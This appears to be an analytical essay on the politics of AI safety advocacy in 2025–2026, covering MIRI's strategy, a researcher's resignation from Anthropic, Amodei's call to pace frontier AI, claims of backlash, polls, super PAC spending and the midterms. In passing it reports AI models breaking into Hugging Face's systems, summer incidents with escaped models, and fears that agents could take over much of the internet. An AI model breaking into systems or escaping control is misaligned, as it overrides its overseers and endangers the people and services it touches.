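MIRI chose to speak candidly because many groups were already building coalitions, few were being candid, and nobody else seemed to want the role. It doesn't want every organisation to copy it. This division of labour could suit everyone, since blunt speakers can make extinction a normal subject of conversation, negotiators can use the attention to improve a bill, and officials who find MIRI tiresome can still talk to other groups.

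Groups that speak bluntly about extinction also depend on people they criticise. One commenter told Leahy and Alfour that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had made the pair's work far easier by acknowledging the danger, and that the pair regularly quoted them. Another commenter doubted this, because distinguished scientists might have raised the alarm without those companies. The executives' signatures proved useful at least in ControlAI's briefings.

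The arrangement is honest as long as the negotiators believe what they say. Greenblatt could spend years promoting compulsory scaling policies without misleading anyone. The arrangement becomes fragile if the negotiators are pretending, and MIRI made it more so by announcing that many of them privately agreed with MIRI. An official who reads this has good reason to ask the next moderate visitor what she really thinks. He may just think her tactful if she has never denied her fears, but if she has spent three years assuring him that fraud is the worst realistic danger, he will have to reconsider everything she has told him, including the parts that were true.

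More of these private beliefs are becoming public. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau argued that AI company employees who would prefer a ban should say so openly. In September 2026, some employees endorsed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until there were new safety rules. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Officials who had heard only reassurance from AI companies might now trust their lobbyists less and their engineers more, but nobody appears to have asked officials whether they do.

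An adviser can avoid this kind of exposure by stating her belief early and then working on whatever the official can use. García Martínez warns against changing the message to please one party, because the others will find out. After a parliamentarian interrupted her account of a huge problem to ask what he could do about it, she began mentioning practical next steps sooner. She also advises campaigners to decide in advance which parts of a policy they can give up. An official may still laugh during the first meeting and never agree to a second, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

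## Have calls to slow AI provoked a backlash that reduced the advocates' influence?

A backlash is organised or popular opposition that advocacy sets off, as distinct from opposition that would have existed anyway. It involves more people than a single official who tires of an adviser and stops returning her calls. Some opponents of AI safety advocates say the calls for a slowdown provoked a backlash.

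Evidence of a backlash that reduced the advocates' influence would have to show that hostility to them grew, that decisions then moved away from what they wanted, and that their advocacy was the reason. The last part is the hardest to show, because AI companies would dislike regulation even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction, American officials would still worry about falling behind China, and the two parties would still look for things to fight about. It helps to check what opponents were saying before the advocates supposedly provoked them.

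### The turn against "safety" in 2025

In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance told other governments that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He added that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would help the public or the company. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

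The word "safety" had clearly become unwelcome, but in Britain the people who warn of catastrophe lost little beyond the word itself. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the renamed institute would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, so researchers who study discrimination by AI had more reason to feel pushed out. The institute kept studying how people might lose control of AI, and that July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

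Advocates suffered a loss in Washington when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order and called its ideas left-wing, which gives some support to the complaint that advocates made enemies by working through the Biden administration. But Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders that day, on subjects from immigration to the climate, so he would probably have revoked this one no matter who had helped write it.

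David Sacks's best-known attack on Anthropic came in October 2025, after Anthropic's Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the systems his own company was building. Sacks, who is also a venture capitalist, replied that Anthropic was frightening people to capture its regulators, and blamed it for a frenzy of state AI laws. He had also attacked the effective altruist donors behind safety groups. Two weeks earlier, Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, a California AI law that Anthropic had endorsed. Sacks was attacking the company partly for its policy success, so in this case hostility rose along with influence.

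Votes in Congress are a better measure of influence that year. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The White House then tried to put it into a defence bill. When that failed too, it told the Justice Department to act against states with their own AI laws, according to Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. Lori Trahan is a Democratic congresswoman with an AI bill of her own, so she isn't neutral, but the sequence of events is public. She says the administration argued every time that America would lose its lead to China if it adopted guardrails.

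The advocates were on the winning side, but few of the 99 senators who voted to remove the ban did so because of the advocates' main fear, extinction. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was clear he had lost. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove it, was worried about children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy. Many Republican governors opposed the ban because they didn't want to lose their powers.

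The attempted ban also provoked opposition. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report that draws on a Politico investigation, describes it as the turning point when consumer groups, antitrust campaigners and worried AI engineers began to organise. If that is right, the clearest backlash of 2025 was against the industry.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone before 2030. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had left before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from making Anthropic's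 technology sound powerful. He also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what the pressure to win would lead to.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Within 24 hours, at least 22 elected leaders, most of them Democrats, had responded to Coxon's post by calling for legislation, according to Think Big Picture's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, wanted a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, announced the next day that he was signing two more AI bills.

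Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that weekend, giving two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. He thought that a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

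He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it. He stressed that pacing didn't mean halting model training. He also said a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one would behave.

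Sam Altman agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Elon Musk agreed too, but said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already endorsed the idea in July.

On 14 September, President Trump called himself the "Hoax Buster" and wrote that fears of an AI takeover were wilder than "the Global Warming Scam". He compared these fears to his impeachments and blamed the radical left, as NDTV Profit's *Trump’s AI Message* reports. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies'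 executives amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported.

The lawsuit is only an accusation, but it raises a real problem with rivals issuing a warning together. Independent scientists who say that AI is moving too fast add to one another's evidence, but when competing chief executives say it and propose to limit the rate of progress, they may also be describing a cartel. Two days before the president rejected the whole idea, Amodei published an acknowledgment that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

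### Did the advocates overreach?

Opponents say the advocates went too far and provoked a backlash. According to an article in Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the advocates, AI "doomers" held considerable power for years and met little resistance because they passed as neutral experts. In the article's account, their campaign to pace frontier AI development revealed that they really wanted to decide who may build AI. It contends that compliance costs would freeze out small competitors and protect the companies that had already raced ahead, and that the outside evaluators would come from the same San Francisco circle as the people they evaluated. An international regulator would require a deal with China, which the article compares to unilateral disarmament. It concludes that the advocates "awakened a sleeping giant" when they had expected the Trump administration to fall in line.

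The complaint about evaluators has some force, because Amodei's example of an evaluator was METR, whose staff have close social ties to the companies. The complaint about disarmament doesn't fit his essay. The only step he promised to take alone was to let evaluators in, which wouldn't slow anything down by itself. Daniel Kokotajlo's objection was the reverse of Dossier's. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that he said in October that Amodei should lead by slowing down first and not wait for everyone else.

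The backlash account is also wrong about the history, because the critics held their opinions before Coxon and Amodei gave them an occasion to speak. Start-up investors fought SB 1047 loudly in 2024, and Leading the Future had been raising money against AI regulation for a year before Coxon resigned. In September, Vance suggested that the companies' request for regulation might be a "Trojan horse" to protect themselves, but he had said nearly the same thing in Paris 19 months earlier. Trump had announced Stargate, a $500 billion AI investment project, within days of returning to office, and he owned stock in several technology companies (The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*).

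Opponents could make a better argument than Dossier does. By June 2026, the White House had become more open to AI regulation than in 2025, but three months later the president called the danger a hoax. An adviser who had spent the summer talking quietly with the president's staff would have had good reason to be furious with Coxon.

But the administration's decisions didn't follow the president's posts very closely. In October its new Super Intelligence Force met for the first time and commissioned a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), it also told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to set up a way to report AI incidents. Advocates have wanted incident reporting since SB 1047, and Michael had publicly attacked effective altruism only weeks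 before. The administration might have done more without the quarrel, but it is hard to argue that it did less than before.

### Who wrote the hostile posts?

Much of the anger appeared on X. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to trace its source. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the case against the advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a doomer cult, tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

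The most active accounts belonged largely to people and groups with ties to one another, including the White House, Leading the Future, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and an industry-linked group called Innovation Council Action. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) later reported in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that Innovation Council Action's directors include executives at Sacks's investment firm. Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties and by a few on the left who dismiss the fears as company hype.

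Johnston has a stake in the answer. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. The posts he collected attack people like him. He says that well-funded groups are also spreading the message about AI risk and deserve scepticism too.

His method can show who was loudest among the critics he found, but not how much of all the criticism came from the industry, because he picked accounts that were already promoting the hostile case. The spike is also hard to interpret. Suppose hostile posts rose from 100 a day to 1,000 in the week after Coxon resigned, while all posts about AI rose from 10,000 a day to 100,000. Hostile posts would still make up 1% of the total.

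Ties between accounts also don't prove that anybody coordinated them. People with the same interests often react to the same news on the same day without instructions. The Stanford Review used similar evidence about who knew whom and who paid whom to allege that effective altruists had planned the slowdown campaign. Readers who found that evidence unconvincing have reason to be cautious about this evidence too.

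Even if someone did organise the posts, the criticism in them could still be correct. METR does depend on the goodwill of the companies it evaluates, whether or not a super PAC pays people to say so. Organised criticism can also be effective, as advertising can. Johnston thought the campaign was working in many ways and cited the White House, which had reposted the Pentagon's slogan about effective altruism. But he also lists the White House among the campaign's main sources, so the repost is hardly evidence that the campaign persuaded it.

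### What the polls found

David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, measured a jump in attention to AI in the same days as the hostile posts. The argument may even have helped draw that attention, since people hear about a warning when the president denounces it.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported a Politico poll from 13 to 15 September in which 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that people wanted to slow development but not stop it, a position closer to Amodei's request than to PauseAI's.

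AP-NORC's poll of 24 to 28 September is the most useful because Americans had by then had ten days to hear claims that the danger was a hoax. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults polled, including 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Quinnipiac computer scientist Brian O'Neill noted that people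 worried much more about humans using AI to hurt others.

These results suggest that the campaign against the advocates did not turn the public against a slowdown. But they don't show that people trusted Coxon or Amodei, because respondents may think AI is moving too fast for other reasons, such as their electricity bills.

### Super PAC money

Leading the Future started with more than $100 million and a plan to make politicians afraid of regulating AI. By mid-October 2026 it had spent only $28.4 million and reported no new donations for the latest quarter. A spokesman for Ron Conway, one of its founding donors, said he regretted giving it money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a $25 million donation after his staff objected. The group even spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin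 think Leading the Future misjudged how voters would react to the summer's incidents with escaped models.

Groups that favour regulation outspent the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, Ynet reports. This suggests the advocates had become better at raising money, but not necessarily that voters listened to them. According to The Intercept's analysis of election filings, the two largest AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries and then mostly stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races (HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026)). One exception was South Carolina, where a super PAC close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* points out that both networks could also claim winners they had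 backed in primaries (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

### Were the midterms a verdict on the warnings?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with gains in conservative states such as Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. The next morning, Shakeel Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder also funds much AI safety work, so he had some reason to say that AI had decided votes.

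The polls mostly support him. When The New York Times and Siena asked voters in October to name the issue that mattered most to their vote, under 0.5% said AI or data centres and 22% said the economy. In exit polls, though, 56% called AI and data centres a decisive or major factor, Ynet reports. The two figures are compatible, because a voter angry about prices, the war in Iran and corruption may not think to mention AI but may well agree that it mattered if asked directly.

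The data centre measures have the same limitation. Voters decided 41 of them and sided against data centres in 40 (Merchant, *A generative election*, 2026). Twenty-one of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and they ranged from bans to zoning rules, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). People who live near a planned data centre worry about their electricity bills, their water and the noise, so a town can ban one even if no resident thinks AI will kill anyone. Birnbaum and Allison described this local resentment in *Data centres to deepfakes* in June, three months before Coxon came to public attention.

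Most candidates who ran on AI talked about jobs, children and data centres, as messaging researchers had recommended and Anton Leicht had feared. Democrats ran 659 advertisements that mentioned data centres in this election cycle, after running none between 2020 and 2024. An advertisement in Montana did feature Paul Christiano's warning that AI might cause extinction. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia also accused technology executives of digging bunkers while they warned that their own products risk human extinction (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*).

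The size of the Democratic wave also makes individual results hard to interpret. Democrats won all four Republican districts that the safety campaign had focused on. If they had an 80% chance of winning each seat without the campaign's help, and the races were independent, they would win all four about 41% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because whatever helps a party in one district during a wave tends to help it in others.

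AI development may slow anyway. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Some advocates would welcome a slowdown, but they couldn't fairly count it as a sign that people believe them.

### Where the advocates gained and lost

Democratic legislators moved furthest towards the advocates. Trahan wrote in December that strong safety and transparency rules had once seemed the most she could hope for and were now "table stakes". She is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte, to place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and let the government pause a model whose developer fails to control catastrophic risk. The evaluator provision closely resembles what Amodei proposed in September. A safety group had run advertisements against Trahan, so goodwill towards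 the advocates doesn't seem to be her motive. Illinois has passed a requirement for annual outside audits, which California's legislators left out of SB 53.

Many people who want AI regulated trusted Amodei's warning more than they trusted him. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf thought people should take Amodei's essay just seriously enough to stop giving him so much power. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren similarly complained that Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while planning the largest share offering in history. Coxon was much harder to criticise in this way because he had given up his shares.

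AI companies also softened their opposition, at least in what they promised. OpenAI agreed to embedded evaluators, and its employees had pushed Brockman into withdrawing his donation. Hashim expects the companies to soften further as they prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2029.

The advocates' standing with the White House and its allies in technology fell, although it was already low. Concern about AI has also become linked to one party, a newer change that may last longer. In November 2025, Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, described worry about AI as widespread and "without an anchor in one party". Ten months later, the president was telling Republicans that the worry belonged to the radical left, and most of the politicians who answered Coxon were Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats thought AI was moving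 too fast, 22 points higher than the share of Republicans.

A majority of Republicans still agreed, so the president hasn't yet persuaded most of his own voters. But his comparison with global warming is discouraging for advocates. In the late 1990s Republicans and Democrats gave pollsters fairly similar answers about climate change, and they drifted apart over the next decade as their leaders took sides. A single poll can't show whether the parties have begun to divide over AI in the same way. Pollsters would have to ask both parties the same question several more times.

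Advocates would lose influence first in Congress. A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, which favours proposals with support from both parties, and Trump can veto whatever passes (National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026)). Hashim thought Democrats might hold 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Even if all of them voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to pass it, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Obernolte and Moran have already backed AI safety bills, but other Republicans will find it harder to join them if their voters come to see the warning as Democratic.
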